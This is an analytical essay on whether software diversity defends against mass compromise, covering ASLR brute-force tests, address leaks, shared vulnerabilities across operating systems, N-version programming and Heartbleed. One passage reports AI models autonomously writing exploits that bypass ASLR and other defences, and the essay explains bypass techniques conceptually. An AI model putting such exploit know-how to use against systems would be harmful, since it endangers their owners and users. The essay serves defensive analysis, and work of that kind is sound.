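In 2004 Shacham and colleagues tested how long randomisation could hold off an attacker who kept guessing. They attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine, through a buffer overflow that they had added and modelled on a real one. The machine also blocked injected code from running, so they had to reuse functions from a standard library that could start at any of 65,536 memory addresses.

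The researchers first guessed the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same memory layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. From this they learned where the library was, so they could work out the address of the function that runs commands and call it in a second attack. The search should take 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials, they took control in an average of 216 seconds, with times ranging from 29 to 810 seconds.

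Choosing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses an attacker needed, by preventing the attacker from ruling out layouts already tried. The researchers also saw little value in a monitor that shuts the server down after repeated crashes, because anyone could then keep a business offline by provoking crashes. They concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of randomizing the layout was to slow worms slightly. They expected 64-bit machines to solve the problem by offering at least 40 bits of randomness, with each extra bit doubling the number of possible locations.

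Current systems fall short of that. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) explains that a program on an ordinary 64-bit Intel system can use only 47 bits of an address, and that the lowest 12 cannot vary because the system allocates memory in fixed blocks. That leaves at most 35 bits to randomize, and no system tested in the paper reaches that maximum. *LIPPEN* (2026) puts conventional ASLR at 19 to 28 bits. The times below assume that an attacker guesses as fast as in the 2004 test and that nobody intervenes.

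| Random bits | Possible places | Average time at the 2004 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (Linux in the 2004 test) | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 19 (low end in 2026) | 524,288 | 29 minutes |
| 28 (high end in 2026) | 268 million | 10 days |
| 35 (Intel maximum) | 34 billion | 3.6 years |
| 40 (the 2004 forecast) | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

At the low end, guessing is still practical against a server that restarts after every crash, but at the high end an attacker would have to crash the server more than a hundred million times without anyone reacting.

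*The Illusion of Randomness* found Linux's randomisation robust overall, but Windows 11's and macOS's often inadequate for program code and libraries. Even on Linux, library locations became much less random after version 5.18 because of a change meant to improve performance. Windows and macOS also randomise some parts of memory only when the computer starts, so an attacker who controls one program can learn where another program's libraries are. This weakness matters less for the monoculture argument, because layouts can still differ between computers, and a worm must deal with each one.

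### Leaks, phones and AI-written exploits

An attacker does not need to guess if a second flaw reveals an address. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker learns that a harmless function is at 7,312,000 and knows that it is always 12,000 bytes into the library. The library must start at 7,300,000, so the function that runs commands is at 7,305,000. *HAVE* tested a flaw that leaks addresses in this way, and the exploit still worked about a third of the time with the defences on.

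Shuffling the functions within the library would make this calculation fail, but an attacker who can read the program's memory can still find useful code and assemble an exploit from it while the program runs. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) examines this technique.

Leaks restore the monoculture's weakness, because every copy has both the flaw that leaks the address and the flaw that lets the attacker in. An exploit that uses both can work out the right address on each computer it reaches. Artificial diversity often forces an attacker to find two flaws instead of one, but anyone who finds both can attack most of the copies with the same program.

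On some widely used systems, an attacker does not even need a leaked address. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) found that Linux no longer randomised an important region of memory used by the kernel, the core of the operating system, on Android phones with ARM processors. It also found that Google's Pixel phones loaded the kernel at the same physical address every time they started. An attacker could therefore calculate where the kernel's data would be. The maintainers classed both as intended behaviour. Linux's developers had wanted to support adding memory to a running machine, and decided that keeping the randomness as well was not worth the work.

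Some cloud software had no randomisation. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) found that every copy of OSv, a stripped-down system that runs a single program, had a nearly identical memory layout. They added randomisation with little extra complexity.

AI models have also made it much cheaper to write exploits that get around these defences. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), Heelan gave two models a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. They produced more than 40 exploits across six scenarios with various defences. The hardest scenario combined ASLR with several other protections, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours for about $50. The models used known gaps in the defences and found no general way to break them. But in 1997 Forrest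 and colleagues expected variation to protect most sites by making each break-in too laborious to be worthwhile, and that protection weakens when a model can do the work for about $50.

A larger test shows that the defences still stop most attempts. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 898 real vulnerabilities and asked for working exploits, first without standard defences. They then repeated the successful cases with the defences on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. The drop was not due to randomisation alone, because the defences also included barriers inside the browser engine and checks for overwritten memory. The models got past ASLR partly by changing only the low part of an address, most of which never varies, and guessing the few random bits that remained. Dawn Song, a co-author, had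 worked on the 2003 government-funded project to diversify programs automatically.

These results are from spring 2026. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, so the number of surviving exploits in *ExploitGym* probably understates what attackers can do now.

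Randomisation remains most useful against attackers who are not yet on the machine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, expect AI to weaken defences that only make an attack tedious, but count kernel randomisation among the "hard barriers". Their results support this only for remote attacks. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that could be triggered remotely but, after several thousand scans, could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. Once it could run programs on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. Google Project Zero likewise considers kernel randomisation unreliable against local attackers but important against remote ones. On FreeBSD, which does not randomise where its kernel loads, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the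 internet full control of a machine running a common file-sharing service.

The 2003 report focused mainly on attacks that arrive over the network, so this supports the case for one platform with varied copies. Web browsers are an exception because they routinely run untrusted code, which gives a remote attacker many of the advantages of a local one. In the *ExploitGym* test, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 browser-engine exploits still worked with the defences on.

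### What every copy still shares

Some attacks do not depend on memory addresses. A logic error is a mistake in what a program does, such as a login page that lets someone in without the right password. Moving the login code elsewhere in memory does not prevent the attack, because the attacker does not need to know where the code is. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found many such errors, including one in a widely used cryptography library that let an attacker get past a check on certificates, the digital documents that prove identity.

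Birman and Schneider extended the point to standards, which they called a form of monoculture. When many products follow one standard, a weakness in its design exposes all of them. They worried most about web standards that let a page or an email run downloaded code, such as JavaScript. Email was becoming "a kind of operating system" that could run programs and open files, and nobody understood its vulnerabilities well. They thought the long-term danger might be greater than that of Windows, because these standards work on every platform.

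Geer had argued that computers can share a protocol safely if different programs implement it. This protects against a mistake in one program's code, but if the mistake is in the standard, every program that follows it correctly has the mistake too, and neither Vista's randomisation nor a switch to Linux will help. Birman and Schneider wanted the Air Force to keep using email and the web, but recommended adopting new standards cautiously and finding better ways to isolate downloaded code.

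They had a similar worry about running many servers on one physical machine. All the servers share the software that keeps them apart, so an attacker who breaks it controls every one of them.

### Whose victory was Vista?

Geer told eWeek in 2006 that Microsoft's plans for Vista gave him a sense of "total vindication". He had good reason to feel vindicated about the danger of a monoculture. Microsoft's Lipner and Schmidt had denied that a monoculture existed, but the company was now making copies of Windows differ from one another, which makes sense only if identical copies help attackers.

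The remedies proposed in 2003 fared worse. Geer and his co-authors had wanted customers to spread across several platforms, but Vista's ASLR offered some of the same protection to people who stayed with Windows. Buyers had good reason to prefer a single platform. After Slammer disrupted Continental Airlines, the company considered using more than one, its director of information security, Andre Gold, told eWeek. It decided against this because each platform would need its own specialist staff. ASLR doesn't require extra specialists, although Shacham and colleagues note that randomised programs are harder to debug and support.

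The critics were therefore right that buying several platforms was an expensive way to get diversity, but some of them did not foresee a cheaper way. In June 2004, Microsoft's Scott Charney said that the solution Geer wanted was 50 to 100 years away. Less than two years later, Microsoft announced ASLR for Vista. ASLR was a much smaller change than giving every machine its own instruction set, but it came from the same idea.

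Geer's preference for separate platforms still has some merit where automatic variation fails. If a logic error in Windows lets strangers in without a password, they can get into every randomised copy, and only machines running software without that error will keep them out.

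## Limiting mass failure or keeping out every intruder

A second platform can keep part of a network running when the first one fails, but it also gives intruders another set of flaws to use. The 2003 report warned above all that most computers could fail at once. Some of its critics were thinking of a company that wants to keep out every intruder. A mixture of systems can make mass failure much rarer but single break-ins more common, so part of the dispute arose because people were counting different losses.

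### One platform or ten

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of holding an exploit for any given platform, and that these chances are independent. This assumption favors diversity, because real systems share some flaws. If every computer runs the same platform, the chance of losing them all is 10 percent. With ten equally common platforms, the attacker needs ten exploits to disable every computer, and the chance of having them all is 0.1 to the power 10, or one in ten billion. But a single exploit is enough to disable a tenth of the computers, and the chance of having at least one is 1 minus 0.9 to the power 10, or about 65 percent.

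| Equal platforms | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing everything | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.16% | one in ten billion | 10% |

The average stays at 10 percent because each computer is as likely as before to run a platform that the attacker can break. Diversity therefore helps when the main concern is losing the whole network, but hurts when the attacker needs to breach only one computer. Troy Laurin described the same trade-off in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005), saying that a mixture minimises the chance that one worm takes out the whole network but maximises the chance that it takes out part of it.

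In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian calls a system "weakest link" if its reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort to protect it, and "best shot" if it depends on whoever makes the most. A company that must prevent every breach has a weakest-link problem, while a country that needs only some of its computers to survive an attack is closer to best shot.

The 2003 report proposed a 50 percent cap on any one operating system, which two equal platforms would satisfy. If a society can get by on half its computers, adding the second platform cuts the risk of disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent. If losing half is already a disaster, the risk nearly doubles, to 19 percent, because the failure of either platform is enough. The 43 percent threshold that Geer took from Sean Gorman's work suggests that losing half would be a disaster, and a cap of a third would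 suit that threshold much better.

All these figures assume that the attacker's chance against each platform stays the same however many platforms there are. Kletnieks (2004), in *Diversity as defense*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, considered an attacker with only one exploit. Kletnieks put the chance that a Windows exploit would suit a given target at 86 percent. If ten products each had a tenth of the market, and the attacker couldn't easily tell which one a target ran, the exploit would miss about nine times in ten. Diversity therefore reduces the average loss as well as the worst loss when the attacker has only one exploit.

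Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, also emphasise the resources an attacker needs. In a uniform population one exploit works on many systems, while in a diverse one the attacker must spend resources again for each target. They compare diversity to immunising a population against disease, but expect the protection to wear off as attackers learn what the different versions have in common.

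Attackers may also put less work into breaking a rare platform. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attacks on a system that many AI agents share. The attacker's expected gain is proportional to the chance of success times the number of agents that rely on the system, and the cost of the attack rises with the square of the chance of success. So the attacker does best by aiming for a chance of success proportional to the number of agents, until success is certain.

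If the same rule held for operating systems, a platform with a tenth of the users would face a 1 percent risk instead of 10 percent. With ten such platforms, the chance of at least one being breached would be 9.6 percent, slightly lower than with a single platform, and the average share lost would fall to 1 percent. Diversity would then be no worse even for people who fear a single breach. But the model describes an attacker who wants as many victims as possible. A spy who wants one company's designs will attack whatever that company runs, however few others use it.

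### Secret files and destructive worms

Geer's column of December 2005 set off an argument between security bloggers. Thomas Ptacek criticised it, and Halvar Flake, who wrote exploits, took Ptacek's side with an example that *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005) quotes. In the example, an organisation stores a valuable file, such as an archive of source code, on a few of its computers chosen at random. Flake wrote "Joy. Please diversify!" because if the organisation ran several operating systems, he could use an exploit for any one that held a copy, whereas if it ran only one, he would need an exploit for that particular system.

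With the chances used above, storing copies on three different platforms would raise Flake's chance of stealing the file from 10 percent to 27 percent.

In *Thoughts on Monoculture*, a post on his blog TaoSecurity, Richard Bejtlich accepted this reasoning for an organisation that wants to keep a file secret. He then considered one that mainly wants to avoid losing the file. If a worm wipes the hard disk of every computer with a certain flaw, an organisation whose computers all have that flaw loses every copy, while one with a mix of systems still has the copies on the others. In the three-platform example, the chance of losing all the copies falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Bejtlich told organisations to decide how much they valued confidentiality (keeping information secret), availability (keeping it usable) and integrity (keeping it unaltered) before choosing between monoculture and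 diversity.

Bejtlich was right that survivability was the point. Geer had written that the only two choices were to embrace monoculture, because it allows consistent risk management, or to run from it "in the name of survivability". The 2003 report also set aside ordinary break-ins to concentrate on attacks that could threaten a whole society. Flake's example is a good objection to the claim that diversity makes an organisation more secure in every way, but not to the argument about national collapse.

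Flake's argument helps explain why companies were slow to diversify. A company suffers the whole loss if somebody steals its source code, but only a small part of the loss if half the country's computers fail. It could therefore sensibly choose a single platform, even if the country would be safer with a mixture.

Flake's example also depends on storing complete copies. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, mention secret sharing, which can protect against both theft and destruction. It splits information into pieces so that a fixed number of them is enough to rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing. Suppose an organisation makes three pieces, any two of which are enough, and puts each on a different platform. A thief has to break into two platforms, and so does a vandal, because destroying one piece leaves two. The chance of theft is 2.8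 percent, and so is the chance of destruction, compared with 10 percent for each if all three pieces are on the same platform, where one exploit reaches them all.

Here diversity helps keep data secret as well as preserve it. The method suits backups and passwords better than documents in daily use, because reading a document requires assembling its pieces on one computer, and an intruder on that computer can read it too.

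### One break-in that becomes many

The example of ten platforms assumes that an attacker who breaks into one gains nothing on the other nine. Birman and Schneider warned the Air Force that this is often untrue. Organisations commonly group their computers into what they call enclaves, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. An attacker who uses a flaw found only in Macintoshes to take over one in an enclave can give orders to a Linux server that trusts it. This works even if the server's software has no flaw, because the server is designed to accept orders from computers it trusts.

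Trust attacks, the third of Birman and Schneider's three classes, can turn diversity into a weakness. If every computer in a network of ten platforms trusts every other, an exploit for any one platform can take over the whole network. The chance of losing everything is then 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a uniform network. Misplaced trust doesn't add to the uniform network's risk in this example, because an exploit that works on one of its computers works on all of them.

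Real networks are seldom so open, and Birman and Schneider had no figures on how often attackers spread by exploiting trust. They thought such attacks were becoming more common and gave cross-site scripting as an example. In this attack, an attacker slips code into a web page, and the visitor's browser runs it because it trusts the site. They recommended redesigning networks around "least privilege", which means giving each program and computer only the access it needs. They thought no add-on product could do this. An organisation that buys a second platform before limiting trust in this way may therefore make itself less safe against both kinds of loss.

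Something similar can happen within a single program. In *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, a post for the research firm Securosis, Rich (2010) describes web applications that developers build from several languages and ready-made components. Breaking into any one component can generally expose the whole application, so this variety, which Rich calls "false diversity", gives attackers more ways in without adding protection. For desktop computers, which can keep working when others fail, he recommends a small number of standard platforms, enough that a single flaw can't disable everything but few enough to keep the network manageable.

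In 2010 Schneier judged a network's security mainly by its weakest part. A commenter on his post compared mixed networks to early aircraft that needed both engines to stay in the air, so the second engine made them more dangerous by adding another part that could fail. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues that properly designed secure systems do not depend on every part, and gives the example of a plane that can keep flying after losing an engine. Both comparisons are correct, because the first plane needs both engines and the second does not. Similarly, a second platform makes a network less likely to collapse if the network can run on either one.

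The answer sometimes depends on the attacker's aim. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers consult to find the addresses of websites. The service can continue as long as one of them works, so somebody who wants to stop it by physical attack needs about 13 times the effort of attacking one site. So does an intruder who must guess a separate password for each server. If all 13 share a flaw, however, attacking them all takes little more effort than attacking one, and different software would help. If an intruder can corrupt one server in a way that subverts the rest, every additional server is another place to break in, whatever software it runs.

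### Geer's company of 5,000

Geer wanted survivability, but the main calculation in his 2005 column assumes that one infected computer means the loss of the whole company. Under that assumption, a company with 5,000 computers has an even chance of a general infection when each computer's risk is about 1 in 7,200.

He applied the same formula to web browsing. There were about 25 million websites, and he assumed that each employee visited one at random. If about 3,400 of them, or roughly one in 7,200, could infect a visitor, the 5,000 visits would have a better than even chance of infecting the company. For a company with 100,000 employees, about 175 infected sites would be enough.

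A Schneier on Security reader who signed as Joe A objected that the formula assumes independent infections, although identical computers tend to catch the same ones. The objection is correct and matters more than Joe A suggested. If the 5,000 computers are so alike that an attack infects either all of them or none, the chance of a general infection is the same as the risk to one computer, 1 in 7,200 instead of 1 in 2. The formula therefore fits a company with varied computers better than one with identical computers, which is a problem for an argument against uniformity.

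Differences in web browsing partly protect a uniform company from mass infection, because identical computers meet infected sites at different times when their users read different pages. But employees do not choose sites at random, and a popular site that became infected would reach many of them together, so the true risk to a uniform company probably lies between the two extremes.

The formula's other assumption is that an infection spreads freely once it is inside, through what Geer called a "soft chewy interior". Another reader, Filias Cupio, thought this was the part to fix. A company with 1,000 computers that wants no more than 100 of one kind on a single network could support ten operating systems, or it could keep one and divide the network into ten sections with firewalls between them. Cupio implied that dividing the network scales better.

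Geer's own numbers support Filias Cupio. At a risk of 1 in 7,200 per computer, if infections spread freely, the company loses an average of 2,500 computers, because it has an even chance of losing all 5,000. If firewalls divide the network into 50 sections of 100 and confine each infection to its section, the average loss is about 69. If the company instead runs ten operating systems, and infections spread only between computers with the same system, the average loss is about 335. The chance that at least one computer becomes infected is 50 percent in all three cases.

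It is also much easier to add firewalls than operating systems. Firewalls must let through some traffic that staff need between sections, however, and an attack that uses this traffic or a flaw in the firewall itself can cross them all. A second operating system would still be useful against such an attack. But as it stands, Geer's calculation supports internal barriers at least as strongly as it supports diversity.

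Geer's other estimate can serve as a rough check on free spread. He put 15 percent of the world's PCs under attackers' control, but the corrected arithmetic gives 1.5 percent. A reader called Chris pointed out the error on the day Schneier linked to the column. Someone else suggested that the printer had dropped a decimal point. Chris doubted this because the percentage would also have had to lose its decimal point, and Geer was unlikely to have said that 1.5 percent "feels high".

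Even 1.5 percent is more than 100 times the risk per machine at which Geer expected a company with 5,000 PCs to have a 50 percent chance of a general infection. If company PCs were as likely as other PCs to be under an attacker's control, that company would have had about 75 compromised machines at any time. Yet most large companies were working normally. Either their computers were over 100 times safer than the average PC, or one infected machine did not usually bring down the rest.

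Computers that keep working may still be giving away secrets. Geer mentioned a defence contractor with classified data where his colleagues had found some kind of spyware on 70 percent of the desktops. The section head's desk had two keyloggers, which record everything a person types. Geer offered this as evidence that infection rates were generally high, but it better illustrates the loss Flake had in mind, because a keylogger is useful to a spy only while the computer works.

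## Whether different systems fail separately

The example of ten platforms depends on the assumption that an attacker's chances against each one are independent. If the same flaw often appears in several platforms, a mixture protects much less than calculated. Some researchers have tested the assumption by having many people write the same program and counting how often the programs fail together. Others have searched public records for vulnerabilities that affect more than one product.

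### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Since the 1970s some engineers have tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the majority's answer is accepted. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

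In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

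Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, about 127 tests would have had multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the average pair. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those inputs, although it failed only 936 times in all. If their failures had been unrelated, the two would probably never have failed together.

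Different programmers had made the same mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is not always true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The most experienced programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

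Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Their conclusion covered only one small program, and they said only that a system with several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicts. Such a system could still be useful.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software must be very reliable. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in ten billion. A million tests would almost certainly show no joint failures, but they would probably show none even if the true rate were a thousand times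 higher.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the students. They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 results passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Using a different language often made no difference, as 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the problem called for the smallest circle that contains them.

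Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios and found an average of 131 failures per trio, compared with 387 per program. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two good programs outvote it. No trio failed more than 419 times. This pattern would fit a group of about 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, about 31 percent of trios would contain at least two of those programs and give the wrong answer on those inputs, which is close to the 32 percent of trios that had failures. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not the one that many programs shared.

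Both experiments gave every programmer the same specification, and Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much that contributes to shared mistakes. Both also used random inputs, which are suitable for testing how a program handles accidents, but an attacker chooses the input. In the 1986 experiment, a random input caused a joint failure only about once in 800 tests, but an attacker who found one such input could use it every time. The more worrying result for security is that half the faults appeared in more than one program.

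### Products from different makers

Competing companies seldom work from a common specification, so their products should have less in common than 27 programs written for the same assignment. Han, Gao and Deng tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, using 6,340 vulnerabilities published in 2007. They focused on the 2,627 entries for application software, such as browsers and word processors, and looked for flaws in products that could substitute for each other.

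After merging duplicate entries, the study found 410 flaws that affected more than one product. Only 29 of these affected products that did the same job, so substitutes rarely shared a flaw. For 20 of the 29, the study found attack code for all the affected products. In 14 of those cases the same code worked on all of them, though some of it could only make a program hang or crash.

Running one product on several operating systems gave weaker protection. Han and colleagues sampled 300 flaws that each affected a single product. In 137 cases the product ran on more than one operating system, and in 116 of those the flaw was present on more than one system too. An attacker would usually need different code for each system, because memory layouts and system commands differ. The shared flaws support the objection to the 2003 proposal to make Microsoft offer Office for Linux and Mac OS. Most of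 Office's flaws would probably have been present in those versions too, although an exploit written for Windows might not have worked on them.

The largest group of flaws in 2007, with 2,893, was in scripts that run on web servers. These scripts rarely deal directly with the operating system, so the same attack is likely to work whichever system the server runs.

For operating systems themselves, the best evidence comes from Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, a group in Portugal, Britain and Brazil. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011) examined 1,887 flaws in 11 server systems, using the US government's National Vulnerability Database. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013) extended the study to 2,270 flaws reported between 1994 and 2011. The table shows some of the 55 possible pairs of these systems. Its last column excludes flaws in applications and flaws that an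 attacker cannot use over a network. Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu are Linux distributions, which package Linux with other software. Solaris and the three systems with BSD in their names descend from Unix.

| Pair | Known flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared, remote, outside applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 | 85 |
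| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 6 |
| FreeBSD and Windows 2000 | 279 and 495 | 4 | 4 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

Systems shared many flaws if they had a common ancestor and very few otherwise. Of the known flaws in Windows 2008, 84 percent were also in Windows 2003, so a cap on market share that counted them as two systems would have achieved little. Nine pairs shared no flaws, according to the full list of pairs (the paper's text gives 11). Five of the nine include OpenSolaris, which had only 31 known flaws, so those five are weak evidence that different systems fail separately.

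A buyer has to choose systems before knowing their future flaws. To test whether past flaws can guide that choice, Garcia and colleagues picked the four systems that had shared the fewest flaws reported up to 2005: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Between 2006 and 2010, only one remote flaw outside applications affected more than one of the four. Four identical copies of Debian, the best single system by the earlier record, would have shared nine such flaws. This is the strongest result in favour of buying from several makers, because the systems were chosen using only flaws reported before the test period.

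The counts are probably too low, because the database does not always list every product that a flaw affects. One entry from 2001, for a flaw in a remote login program, lists four systems but not Debian or Red Hat, even though it links to notices from both. The 2011 paper says that one flaw in TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, affected nine of the 11 systems, while the 2013 paper lists only six for the same flaw. Han and colleagues found that 71 of the 111 Linux flaws from 2007 affected more than one distribution, a much higher share than the table suggests for Debian and Red Hat.

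Rajnovic, whose work Garcia and colleagues cite, counted flaws shared between makers rather than between operating systems. Of 2,356 flaws that a US government centre described between 2000 and 2010, 21 percent affected products from more than one maker. Many of these were probably in applications, so the figure does not contradict the table, but it does show that using products from different makers does not guarantee separate flaws. None of these studies could count actual attacks, and Coffman and Gearhart say that diversity is no panacea because its effectiveness is hard to measure reliably.

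Even if two systems share no flaws, an attacker's chances against them may not be independent. Windows 2003 and Red Hat had hundreds of flaws each, and a team skilled enough to find an exploit for one can probably find one for the other. In the earlier example, two independent platforms with a 10 percent risk each would both be compromised 1 percent of the time. If an attacker who can break one has an even chance of breaking the other, both will be compromised 5 percent of the time. That is five times the risk with independent platforms, but still half the risk of total loss with a single platform.

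### Adding a weaker system

A second platform may also be easier to break than the first. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated a company with three servers and 2,000 desktop computers, each with a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor. The attacker had an exploit for every vulnerability and tried to spread from one computer to the next.

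In one test, the first operating system had a 20 percent chance of being vulnerable and the second had a 40 percent chance. When every computer ran the first system, the attacker controlled 36.9 percent of the applications. When each computer ran one of the two systems at random, the figure rose to 45.1 percent. By contrast, moving about half the computers to a browser with half the risk of being vulnerable reduced the share of compromised applications from 40.8 to 38.9 percent.

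The set-up nearly guarantees these results, because a mixture of a strong system and a weak one will usually lose a share somewhere between what each would lose alone. Chen and colleagues report the average share of applications lost, whereas the 2003 report focused mainly on the risk of losing nearly everything at once. Average losses can rise even as that risk falls. Suppose a company runs all its computers on a platform with a 10 percent chance of failing, then moves half of them to one with a 20 percent chance. If the platforms fail independently, the company's average loss rises from 10 to 15 percent of its computers, but its chance of losing all of them falls from 10 to 2 percent.

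The simulation is a fair warning to a company that wants to minimise break-ins. It also supports some of the critics' recommendations. The two most effective defences in the model were reducing the number of exploitable flaws and blocking all communication between programs unless it was explicitly allowed. Chen and colleagues also found that treating vulnerabilities in different versions as independent makes an attack look harder than it is.

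### How much variety is enough?

Market shares are easier to find than shared flaws. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) uses a formula from ecology to turn these shares into a single measure of diversity. If *p* is the share of each system, the diversity is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), which is the number of equally common systems that would be equally diverse. Two systems with half the market each score 2, and two with 75 and 25 percent score 1.75.

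In June 2013 Windows ran on 91.5 percent of desktop computers, Mac OS on 7.2 percent and Linux on 1.3 percent, which gives a score of 1.39. The 50 percent cap proposed in 2003 would have guaranteed a score of at least 2. Counting every version of each system separately raises the score to 3.97, but this is unrealistic because versions of Windows share so much code.

The world's 500 fastest supercomputers scored even lower, at 1.27, because nearly all of them ran Linux. Their owners had expert staff and could have used something else, and no company could lock them in to Linux, which anyone may copy and change. This fits Ed Felten's argument that buyers with a free choice may still all choose the same product.

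A government cannot work out from a diversity score how much variety it needs. The 43 percent threshold that Geer used comes from a simulation by Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*. Their simulated network had 12,000 nodes, which could represent routers or websites. As on the real internet, most nodes had only a few links and a small number had very many.

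All the nodes started as one kind. The researchers changed a random 1 percent to a second kind and released an attack that affected only that kind. Once the attack had spread, they counted the nodes with no connections left and those with only one. They repeated this with 2 percent, 3 percent and so on, until every node was vulnerable. The number of disconnected nodes rose steadily up to 43 percent and then jumped almost vertically, and large parts of the network could no longer reach one another.

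When the researchers made the best-connected nodes vulnerable first, the comparable point was about 17 percent. A product used at the centre of a network can therefore be dangerous with a much smaller market share.

Gorman and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as "hard numbers" for making decisions, because a different network, attack or vulnerability could change them a great deal. Another reason for caution is that, in the procedure they describe, nobody patches or repairs a node while the attack spreads. The sudden jump is also a little surprising, since they cite earlier research in which networks of this type withstood random losses well.

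More importantly, the simulation measures whether a network stays connected, which depends on machines that relay other people's traffic. Desktop computers do not normally do this, so the figure fit Geer's argument about Windows poorly. It would have better supported an argument about routers, most of which came from Cisco.

If the thresholds were right, three equally common platforms would keep each one's share below 43 percent, and six would keep it just below 17 percent. According to eWEEK, Scott Charney said at the USENIX debate in June 2004 that millions would be needed. His reasoning supports only about 500. That is still far more than six because he was considering floods of traffic, which a tiny share of machines can cause. Three or six platforms might keep a network connected but do almost nothing against such floods. All of these numbers assume that the platforms share no flaws.

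### The library inside the product

In April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt internet traffic, fixed a flaw called Heartbleed. Two computers with an encrypted connection can send each other a short message to check that the connection still works. The sender states how long the message is, and the receiver returns that many bytes. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory, which could include passwords or the secret key that proved a website's identity.

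Competing products used the same encryption library, OpenSSL. Heartbleed exposed websites that ran Apache or its rival nginx, network equipment from Cisco and Juniper, and some Android phones. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, estimated that the flaw affected about half a million websites, or 17.5 percent of those with a trusted security certificate. It did not affect Microsoft's web server, which used Microsoft's own encryption library, or older versions of OpenSSL, which lacked the faulty feature.

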